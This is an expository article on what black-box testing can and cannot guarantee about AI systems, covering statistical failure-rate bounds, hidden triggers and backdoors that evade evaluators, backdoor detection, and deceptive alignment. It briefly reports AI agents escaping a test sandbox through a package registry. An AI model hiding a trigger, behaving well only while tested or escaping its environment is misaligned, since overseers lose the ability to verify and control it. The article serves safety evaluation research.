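# Model-agnostic and assumption-based guarantees for black-box AI systems

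## What a guarantee about an AI system states

A guarantee about an AI system is a statement about its behaviour that holds, with certainty or with a stated confidence, whenever the listed assumptions are true. Older branches of engineering routinely use such statements. Levy and Perl cite aviation as an example in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be at most one in a billion per hour of operation. They found no comparable number in any major AI regulation.

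A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, are set by training on data rather than by a programmer. Outsiders often cannot see the weights, and people who can see them still struggle to work out what the network will do. Much of the work on guarantees therefore treats the system as a black box, known only through its inputs and outputs. A guarantee is model-agnostic if it assumes nothing about the system's internals. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) write that perhaps the main benefit of black-box audits is that they are model-agnostic, so the auditor can keep the same test when the developer changes the architecture.

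### A language model and a clean test

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at temperature zero the program picks the most probable token each time.

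Because the program samples its answers, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a trial that held prompts and settings fixed and drew 100 samples for each configuration. Every model produced some failures, and the failure rate was still about 5.5% at temperature zero. Some of those failures may come from prompts that fail every time, but a single harmless answer still does not show that a prompt is safe.

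Now suppose that an evaluator sends an AI assistant 3,000 prompts and collects one answer to each. A grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an answer breaks the rules, finds no violation. The evaluator might wish to conclude any of the following:

1. The assistant's average failure rate is low.
2. The assistant does not fail on any prompt close to a given prompt.
3. The assistant does not fail on any prompt at all.
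4. The assistant reaches its answers by sound reasoning.

These are very different claims. To see how different, it helps to take a guarantee apart.

Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, have long separated the parts of a guarantee. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to any verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be verified. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task for a learned model as D, M ⊨ P, which reads "given data D, model M satisfies property P". She includes D to make assumptions about the data explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) similarly uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a system that an evaluator may only be able to test from outside, five parts matter: the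 specification, the inputs it covers, the evaluator's access, the assumptions and the strength of the conclusion.

### The specification

The specification is the exact property that the guarantee asserts, and writing it is often the hardest step. Seshia and colleagues question how anyone could specify the module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. That works because distance is measurable, unlike a property such as "gives no harmful advice". Wing accepts that people will be able to verify only what they can formalize.

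For a chat assistant, the working specification is usually whatever the grader flags. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which describes a method for steering language models away from unsafe text, disclaims any worst-case guarantee because one would require a perfect safety classifier for all possible prompts and outputs, which no finite set of safety data can supply. With an imperfect grader, the evaluator's 3,000 clean verdicts depend on the grader as well as the assistant. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, who flags borderline answers, produces a higher harm rate for the same model.

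The specification also has to state what is being counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Four of the 328 test prompts (1.2%) led to a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

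### Average case and worst case

Let v(x) be the probability that the system's answer to input x violates the specification. A guarantee for a single input x has the form v(x) ≤ η, where η is a small number. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a region S, so the largest value of v(x) in S is at most η. An average-case guarantee bounds the failure rate, which is the mean of v(x) over inputs drawn from a distribution D, by some number δ.

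A worst-case bound over S implies the same bound on the average for any distribution of inputs within S, but the average can be far lower than the worst case. Suppose one prompt in a million always makes the assistant misbehave and no other prompt ever does. The average failure rate is one in a million, but the worst case is certain failure. A user who knows the bad prompt can enter it repeatedly, and the average over everyone else's prompts does not predict what that user will get.

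An average-case claim is incomplete unless it states the distribution it averages over. Wing argues that nobody should want a property to hold for all distributions, because a learned model is meant to work only on those that occur in the world.

A worst-case claim, such as "no violation on any input", is a universal statement. One counterexample refutes it, and no finite list of passed tests establishes it unless the list is known to be complete (Kang and Kim, 2026, *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*). Sometimes it is feasible to test every case. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the horizon was 42. There are fewer than two thousand pairs of whole numbers up to 42, so a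 tester can try them all. The result covers only one wording of the question, so the paper recommends measuring with several wordings and keeping the lowest value.

Prompts in general are another matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just twenty tokens.

### Access

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Token-probability access adds the model's probability for each possible next token. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an output. Cen and Alur point out that these levels form a strict order, since anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities.

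At the middle level, an evaluator can read token probabilities and use them to compute the probability of a particular answer without sampling it. The evaluator feeds the answer through the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, a black-box evaluator would need around a million samples to expect to see it once.

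Other writers define the levels of access slightly differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use a broader middle category, "grey-box", that also includes some internal activations and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. They report that outside evaluators of leading models often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation and training methods, which helps an auditor decide what to test but isn't a way of observing the model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, divides black-box evaluators into passive ones, who draw inputs at random, and adaptive ones, who choose each query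 based on earlier answers.

### Assumptions that remain

A guarantee that makes no assumptions about a system's internals still makes other assumptions. Every guarantee presupposes a specification, and most presuppose a trustworthy grader or a rule for sampling the test inputs. If the evaluator with 3,000 clean answers wrote all the prompts on a single topic, the result provides little information about other topics.

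Levy and Perl's certificate, for example, requires no access to weights or architecture. Before any testing, an authority fixes an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. A procedure called RoMA then makes many small random changes to an input and, for each change, records the highest confidence score that the system gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether those scores follow a normal distribution, applying a mathematical transformation first if necessary. If they do, the normal curve gives the probability that a random change will push a wrong answer's score over a confidence threshold.

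The method assumes a sampling rule, a particular shape for the scores, and changes that arise at random rather than from an attacker. The certificate does not hold outside the chosen domain. The procedure also uses confidence scores, which for a language model correspond to token probabilities, and an evaluator with strictly black-box access does not have these.

A guarantee also depends on the assumption that the tested system is the one in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that when a developer keeps updating a model after release, an evaluation describes an earlier version, and guarantees weaken as the weights change.

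Even a safety proof depends on conditions, and Kang and Kim list four. The proof-checking program must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. The underlying mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. They illustrate the last condition with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software. The testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof about the testers' model of the environment would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

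### Strength: guarantees, estimates and clean records

Some guarantees are certain if their assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but says that methods at the time could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

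A statistical guarantee usually includes two numbers, which readers often confuse. In "the failure rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence", the 1% is a limit on the system's failure rate, while the 95% describes the procedure used to calculate that limit. Over many repeated uses, at least 95% of the limits the procedure produces are true. This does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

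An estimate is weaker than a guarantee because it is a best guess at a quantity, with no stated limit on its error. The evaluator's best guess from 0 violations in 3,000 answers is a failure rate of zero, but that figure shouldn't be taken as exact. Estimates can still be very good. When researchers applied RoMA to language models and simulated typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. Yet Levy and Perl cite an exhaustive count in which the method's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, though nothing in the method guaranteed this accuracy.

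A statement that no failures are known is weaker still, because it covers only what has been observed so far and includes no number. Kaur objects to laboratories that report only that they observed no harmful outputs, and wants them to state an upper bound on the harm rate instead. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, that bound is about one in 174 at 95% confidence, assuming the trials are roughly independent. The bound sounds less reassuring, but it is a claim that later evidence could show to be false.

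### What the four claims would need

The 3,000 clean answers come closest to supporting the claim that the average failure rate is low. If the prompts are an independent random sample of real use and the grader is reliable, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Both conditions need evidence beyond the 3,000 answers.

A claim about prompts close to a given prompt needs a definition of "close", for example all versions with up to three words changed. Passing on the original prompt is weak evidence that the system will pass on the close ones. Levy and Perl cite a study by Stanovsky and colleagues in which slight format changes that preserved the meaning made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20 percent. There are usually too many close prompts to test one by one, so the evaluator needs an argument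 that covers all of them.

A larger sample cannot establish the claim about every prompt, because some prompts will always be untested. That claim needs a proof. Kang and Kim describe how a finite proof usually covers unlimited inputs. It identifies a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Engineers have done this for ordinary software, but for an assistant they would also need a specification precise enough for a proof.

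The claim about sound reasoning concerns how the system computes its outputs, not the outputs themselves. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical input–output behaviour can perform radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. One assistant might refuse a request because it infers that the request is dangerous, and another because the request contains a word that often appeared in refused examples during training. Both could pass all 3,000 tests. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs either prompts on which they would answer differently or some way to examine the computation.

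## What testing inputs and outputs cannot establish

Two systems that differ on some prompts can still pass the same test if it includes none of those prompts. Suppose one assistant is safe on every input. Another gives the same answers with the same probabilities, except on a small set of inputs where it always does harm. Those inputs share a hidden trigger, which could be a phrase, a topic or any other condition the system can compute from its input. An evaluator with black-box access must estimate how often one of the two assistants will fail in use, without knowing which one it is.

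If no test prompt falls in the trigger set, the evaluator learns nothing about which of the two assistants they are testing, because both would produce the same transcript of prompts and answers with the same probability. Anything the evaluator calculates from that transcript, even with a stricter grader or a better statistical method, will be the same for both assistants, although the correct conclusions about them differ.

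A trigger can exist without anyone planting it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow. An owner in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip, so a fault that appears only in snow would occur far more often for that owner than it did in testing.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test prompt in 20,000 but in half of the prompts the assistants receive in use. After 3,000 clean answers, the 0.1% limit on the failure rate still holds for both assistants on the test distribution. But in use, one never fails and the other fails half the time.

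### How large the error must be

Srivastava turns this argument into a lower bound on the error of any estimate. The bound uses total variation distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1.

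Total variation distance also measures how well anyone can tell P from Q. If one of the two is picked with equal probability and a single outcome is drawn from it, the best possible guess about which was picked is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. For the two coins that is 45%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Equivalently, if outcomes are generated in pairs, one from P and one from Q, TV is the smallest achievable probability that the two differ.

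Let m be the number of tests, ε the trigger's probability under the test distribution, and δ its probability under the deployment distribution. The grader gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the gap between the average loss on trigger inputs and the average loss on all other inputs.

1. In a single test, the two assistants can answer differently only if the prompt is in the trigger set. The total variation distance between their results is therefore at most ε.
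2. Over m independent tests, pair the assistants' results so that each pair differs with probability at most ε. All m pairs agree with probability at least (1−ε)^m, so the distance between the two full transcripts is at most 1 − (1−ε)^m.
3. The unsafe assistant's expected loss in use exceeds the safe one's by at least δL.
4. Let a coin toss decide which assistant the evaluator gets, and treat any estimate above the midpoint between the two true values as a vote for "unsafe". The vote is wrong with probability at least (1−ε)^m/2, and a wrong vote means that the estimate is off by at least δL/2.

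Multiplying the last two quantities gives an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1−ε)^m.

This bound applies to the average error over the two assistants, so the expected error is at least this large for at least one of them. With m = 3,000, ε = 1/20,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the factor (1−ε)^m is about 0.861 and the bound is about 0.108. Whatever method the evaluator uses, its estimate of the failure rate will be off by more than ten percentage points on average for at least one of the two assistants.

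Actual strategies do worse than the bound. An evaluator who reports a failure rate of zero after a clean record is exactly right about the safe assistant. The unsafe one also produces a clean record 86% of the time, and the report is then wrong by 0.5, for an average error of about 0.43. An evaluator who hedges by reporting 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 about the safe assistant. The formula understates the minimum error, since a tighter version of step 4 doubles the bound to about 0.215.

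More tests help because the bound shrinks as mε grows. With 60,000 tests, it would be about 0.006. But an evaluator who does not know ε cannot tell whether 60,000 tests are enough.

The bound also depends on the two systems agreeing exactly outside the trigger set. If the unsafe system's answers to ordinary prompts differ slightly from the safe system's, at a total variation distance of 0.001, the differences accumulate over 3,000 tests and the bound falls to about 0.005. But to use these differences, the evaluator would need to know precisely how the safe system answers, and in practice a matching safe system is rarely available for comparison.

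### When the evaluator chooses the queries

The bound above covers only passive evaluators. To limit what adaptive evaluators can achieve, Srivastava constructs triggers with no pattern they could exploit. A hash function assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the trigger set consists of all inputs whose number is below ε. Srivastava picks the hash function at random from a family in which the numbers for any m inputs are independent. Clean answers to earlier queries therefore don't help the evaluator predict the next one, and every new query has the same chance ε of hitting the trigger. Over m queries, the chance of at least one hit is at most mε, which is 15% in the running example.

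The resulting lower bound on expected error is (εL/4)(1−mε). With the same numbers it is about 0.00001, ten thousand times smaller than the bound for random testing, because the two results concern different triggers. Here the trigger is a randomly scattered set of inputs, which covers, on average, the same share ε of every distribution, including the deployment distribution. The unsafe system's average loss in use therefore exceeds the safe one's by only εL, or 0.00005. An evaluator who ignored the tests and declared the system safe would be wrong by only that much on average.

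The adaptive theorem shows that 3,000 well-chosen queries cannot rule out a trigger. It does not show that a missed trigger does much harm on average, though someone who knows an input that activates it can still use it at will.

### What a secret adds, and what cryptography adds

Srivastava also argues that δ can be far larger than ε even when the evaluator picks the queries. The argument uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but can be reversed only by the holder of a secret key. The deployment environment holds the key and attaches a code to every input that passes a check inside the system, so δ = 1. A random n-bit code passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Srivastava concludes that no evaluator with realistic computing time can tell the safe system from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing.

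The conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on the cryptography. The evaluator is assumed to see only inputs and outputs and to be unable to compute the function, so an ordinary password would work just as well. Suppose someone picks a random sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the system misbehaves whenever its input begins with that sequence, and every deployment input does. There are about 10⁴⁷ such sequences, so a billion different guesses would find the right one with probability about 10⁻³⁸. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the evaluator lacks information. Srivastava describes the gap between ε and δ as a computational phenomenon, but the password produces the same gap without any assumption about computation.

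Cryptography starts to matter once the evaluator can read the system's source code or weights, because a plain password could be found there. Srivastava's own check also fails in this case, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. An evaluator who can compute the function forwards can pick any code, work out the input that matches it, and immediately produce a trigger.

Stronger results about backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted on purpose, cover evaluators who read the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient black-box tester can find an input on which it behaves differently from the original. For two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, they proved that no efficient test can recognise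 the altered network even from its weights and training data, provided that certain problems about lattices, or about sparse patterns in random data, are hard.

"Efficient" leaves open whether an evaluator with enormous computing power could succeed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for a large class of deep feedforward networks, no amount of computing would reliably distinguish altered networks from honest ones. The two are close in total variation distance even to someone who has every weight. This particular backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs.

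An evaluator might try the more limited task of flagging triggers as they arrive in use, without judging the whole system. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this task as a game. An attacker starts with a function f and produces an altered function f\* that agrees with f except on a share ε of inputs, including a trigger x\*. A defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which. If the attacker may choose x\*, the defender cannot in general do better than chance, because either function could be the altered version of the other. The paper breaks this symmetry by picking x\* at random after the attacker has fixed f but before the attacker builds f\*.

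With a random trigger, a defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

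The winning method needs only inputs and outputs. The defender trains a fresh model on examples of the suspect's behaviour, uses it to predict the answer to the incoming input, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect's answer, the defender flags the input. Each round must use many more than d examples to predict well, but far fewer than 1/ε so that they are unlikely to include any on which f and f\* differ. Black-box detection is therefore possible in principle if the class of functions is limited and the trigger is random, but it may take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can win the game for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

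### Whether a probe gets around the limit

Srivastava's last theorem concerns an evaluator with white-box access, and at first it looks like a way out. The evaluator has a probe, a program that examines the system's internals as it processes an input and reports whether the trigger condition is active. If the probe is right about a share α₁ of trigger inputs and a share α₀ of all others, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a coin toss has γ = 0. To estimate the expected loss in use to within ε_R, with probability at most η of missing by more, the theorem asks for

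(18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples. The trigger's rarity in testing, ε, has disappeared from the formula.

It has disappeared because this evaluator also receives samples from the deployment distribution, which the black-box evaluators did not. Someone with those samples can run the system on them, grade the answers and take the average, without a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) samples are sufficient. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, that is 738 deployment samples. The theorem uses about 39,000 even with a perfect probe, plus the same number of test samples. Both formulas give sufficient numbers, and a better analysis might lower either, but the comparison shows that the gain comes from the deployment samples rather than the probe. In the running example, ten deployment prompts would include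 a trigger with probability 99.9%.

The proof is also flawed. It relies on estimating the average loss on trigger inputs from the test samples, where triggers are rare. With ε = 1/20,000, about 39,000 test samples contain about two triggers on average, and about 14% of the time they contain none. The average then can't be estimated, and this alone happens more often than the 5% failure rate the theorem allows.

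Even if the losses came from deployment samples, an imperfect probe would still give a wrong estimate, because the paper's correction for probe errors is wrong. Suppose 10% of deployment inputs are triggers, the system fails on every trigger and on no other input, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs. The true failure rate is 10%, but with unlimited data the corrected estimate converges to about 1.2%.

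A good probe could still help by flagging suspicious inputs during use, or by saving work where grading is slow and reading activations is quick. But these benefits differ from the one claimed for the theorem.

### Whether trained systems resemble the worst case

One objection is that the unsafe systems in these proofs are artificial. Srivastava accepts that the bounds come from worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. If ordinary training almost never produces such systems, a test that finds no unsafe behavior might be good evidence of safety.

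An evaluator's confidence after testing depends partly on their estimate before testing. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the system has a trigger covering one test prompt in 20,000. After 3,000 clean answers, that chance falls to about 0.86%. If the trigger covered one test prompt in 1,000, the same tests would lower it to 0.05%. For rare triggers, nearly all of the reassurance comes from the initial 1% estimate, which has to be based on something other than the test.

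One source is theory about what training can produce. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If the training process succeeds, it can learn that rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process to recover the rule. A rule too hard for any efficient method to learn therefore cannot enter the model this way. The result does not apply to the cryptographic backdoors described above because they enter through other channels, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training.

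Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of sixteen numbers. The easy rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same amount of labelled data reached 85–93%. The hard rule depended on a weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, with secret weights and modular arithmetic. Attackers and defenders both stayed at about 50%, which is chance level, although the attackers' models scored 82–87% on their training examples.

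This removes the cryptographic obstacle but not the sampling one. Kaneko's defender can read the weights and has labelled examples of triggers, while an evaluator with a clean transcript has neither. Kaneko treats getting the examples as a separate problem, and even a rule as simple as a fixed password can be hard to find by chance.

In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger required between one and ten particular strings to appear together, and the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels for one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 samples. The search was also easier than it might have been, because it looked for inputs that produced a harmful reply known in advance.

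Triggers learned in training may be less exact than a password. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes models with planted triggers in which other words also set off the harmful behaviour and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If training tends to make many other inputs act as triggers, ε is larger than the attacker intended and random tests are more likely to include one.

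A broad trigger can still be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The experimenters let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, hoping it would leak memorised information about the trigger. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the trigger, and it was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

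Searches for backdoors that use a model's internals have had mixed results. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and raised no false alarms. The paper also cites a public competition in which searches found about 16% of the triggers, no better than trying random sentences. Khilar's own method compares a model's weights with those of the model it came from and with several clean variants. It identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases, all in models with fewer than half a billion parameters. When the attacker knew the method and trained against it, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

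These detection rates would support the reply if they held up for large models, for searchers who know nothing about the trigger, and for attackers who know the search method. Even then, they would apply only to triggers that researchers planted. Nobody has a comparable sample of triggers that arose by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) nevertheless warns that benign failures in building a model, as well as malice, could produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions.

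The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers a more worrying way for a backdoor to arise, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. The trigger would then depend on the system's reasoning about its situation, which would violate the voting defence's assumption that the trigger is random. According to the essay, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but most trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them, which may have much the same effect.

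It also points to information that the defender lacks in the worst-case proofs. In the cryptographic construction, anyone who holds the attacker's secret key can easily tell the altered function from the original. The developer of an ordinary model can observe the whole training process, and records of that process might similarly help reveal whether the model has been altered, though nobody has yet shown how to use them this way.

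## Failure rates from random testing

Random testing can give a precise bound on how often a system fails on the distribution the test samples from, even though a hidden trigger can keep the test from revealing anything about untested inputs. The bound requires three assumptions: the evaluator draws each test input independently from the distribution of interest, the system does not change during the test, and the grader is always right. If any of these assumptions fails, the arithmetic below is still correct, but the conclusion may be false.

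Let p be the failure rate, which is the average of v(x) over the distribution. Some prompts produce violations more often than others, but each test draws a fresh prompt and samples one answer, so every test fails with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin.

An evaluator can easily break independence by accident. Suppose the evaluator had drawn only 600 prompts and collected five answers to each. Answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so in the worst case the 3,000 answers carry no more information than 600. Memory can also make outcomes dependent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits its method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because in a long conversation or an agent's workflow one outcome affects the next. An evaluator can sometimes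 avoid this problem by counting a whole conversation as one test.

### The bound from a clean record

The bound for a test with no failures takes three steps.

1. If the failure rate is p, all n tests pass with probability (1−p)^n.
2. This probability falls as p rises, and it equals α when p = 1 − α^(1/n).
3. If the true rate is above that value, a clean record had a probability below α.

An evaluator who reports an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n) whenever n tests produce no failures will therefore give a false bound with probability at most α. With n = 3,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.0998%. At 95% confidence, 3/n is a good approximation.

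Clopper and Pearson extended this reasoning in 1934 to tests with some failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability α:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. With k = 0 this reduces to the formula above. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.158%. The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have probability α. For a two-sided 95% interval, the evaluator uses 0.025 at each end, so three failures in 3,000 give a range from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

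Hoeffding's inequality also gives an upper limit on the failure rate, equal to the observed rate plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). For the same 3,000 clean answers, this limit is about 2.2%, more than twenty times the exact bound. If the failure rate really were 2.2%, the chance of 3,000 clean answers would be about 4 in 10³⁰. The limit is this loose because the inequality holds for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including the most variable case, a system that fails half the time. It adds the same margin for every system, although the standard deviation of the observed rate over 3,000 tests is 0.9 percentage points for a system that fails half the time and only 0.06 points for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

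The gap widens as the target rate falls. These are the numbers of clean tests needed for 95% confidence:

| Target failure rate | Exact bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, explains this as the difference between testing and estimating. The number of tests needed is proportional to 1/ε for checking that a rate is below ε, and to 1/ε² for estimating an arbitrary rate to within ε. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when the grader gives scores between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, since the exact formula does not apply to scores.

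### Why size does not matter and rarity does

Neither formula contains the number of weights in the model. The system affects the results only through p, so 3,000 answers with no failures support the same bound for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a trillion. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives this independence from model size as a reason to certify language models by sampling, since methods that analyse the weights do not scale to modern models.

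Rare failures take many tests to detect. A test with far fewer than 1/ε inputs will probably miss a failure that occurs with probability ε. Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many inputs.

An assistant that answers a million requests a day could fail a thousand times a day and still satisfy the 0.1% bound. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues prefer to report the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which is the usual definition of reliability in software engineering. At a failure rate of 0.0998%, that probability is only 37% for a thousand tasks.

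### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss limits of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft and one in a trillion for a processor on urban trains. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the aircraft limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

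Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system averages 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy under test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a good statistical test.

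Littlewood and Strigini consider how an observer's prior beliefs affect the amount of testing needed. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without a failure before the system has an even chance of surviving a billion more. Someone willing to test for only a thousand hours can't reach a very strong conclusion unless they already believed it almost as strongly.

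A good track record for the development process provides only limited assurance. If the process has produced ten successful systems and no failures, the same kind of calculation gives the next system a 1/12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also let the evaluator use prior knowledge, but they start from a set of plausible prior beliefs and report the range of results. This shows how much the results depend on the prior, but it does not provide the missing evidence.

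Butler and Finelli note that testing may still be feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and a tester can run ten a second, the test takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. They thought that few real-time systems would qualify. A chat assistant is a better candidate, because it answers separate requests and an evaluator can run many copies at once. Grading three million answers is realistic, and is enough for a bound of one in a million. For one in a billion, the evaluator would need a grader that almost never misses a violation and three billion answers, which would cost $30 million at a cent each.

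### A certificate for automatic braking

Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians, and they set its allowed failure rate at the aviation target. They divide this rate among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often cars encounter it.

The developer then collects images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian. For each image, RoMA estimates the probability that a random change of the chosen kind will cause the system to make an error. An extension called gRoMA averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is at most 10⁻⁹.

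Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. It is hard to see how any system could meet that target. Even if every image scored zero, the developer would have to test about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to bring the Hoeffding margin alone down to 10⁻⁹ at the 99% confidence they propose, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. They warn that Hoeffding's inequality is "notoriously conservative" and may force developers to abandon safe models, but here it would rule out every model. Applying one random change to each image and counting passes would reduce the requirement to 4.6 billion tests with no failures.

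The certificate would have other gaps. It covers only images that the system classifies correctly, so it excludes a pedestrian the system misses on a clear day. The example compares a probability per image with a target per hour. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would permit far more than one failure in a billion hours. Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for error from the choice of images, not for errors in RoMA's estimate for each one, which relies on extrapolating a normal curve.

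The one-in-a-billion requirement for civil aircraft is a weaker precedent than it seems because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, it excluded software faults. Levy and Perl's scheme is more plausible for modest targets. For a 1% limit at 99% confidence, it would need about 23,000 images if every score were perfect.

### Distributions written as programs

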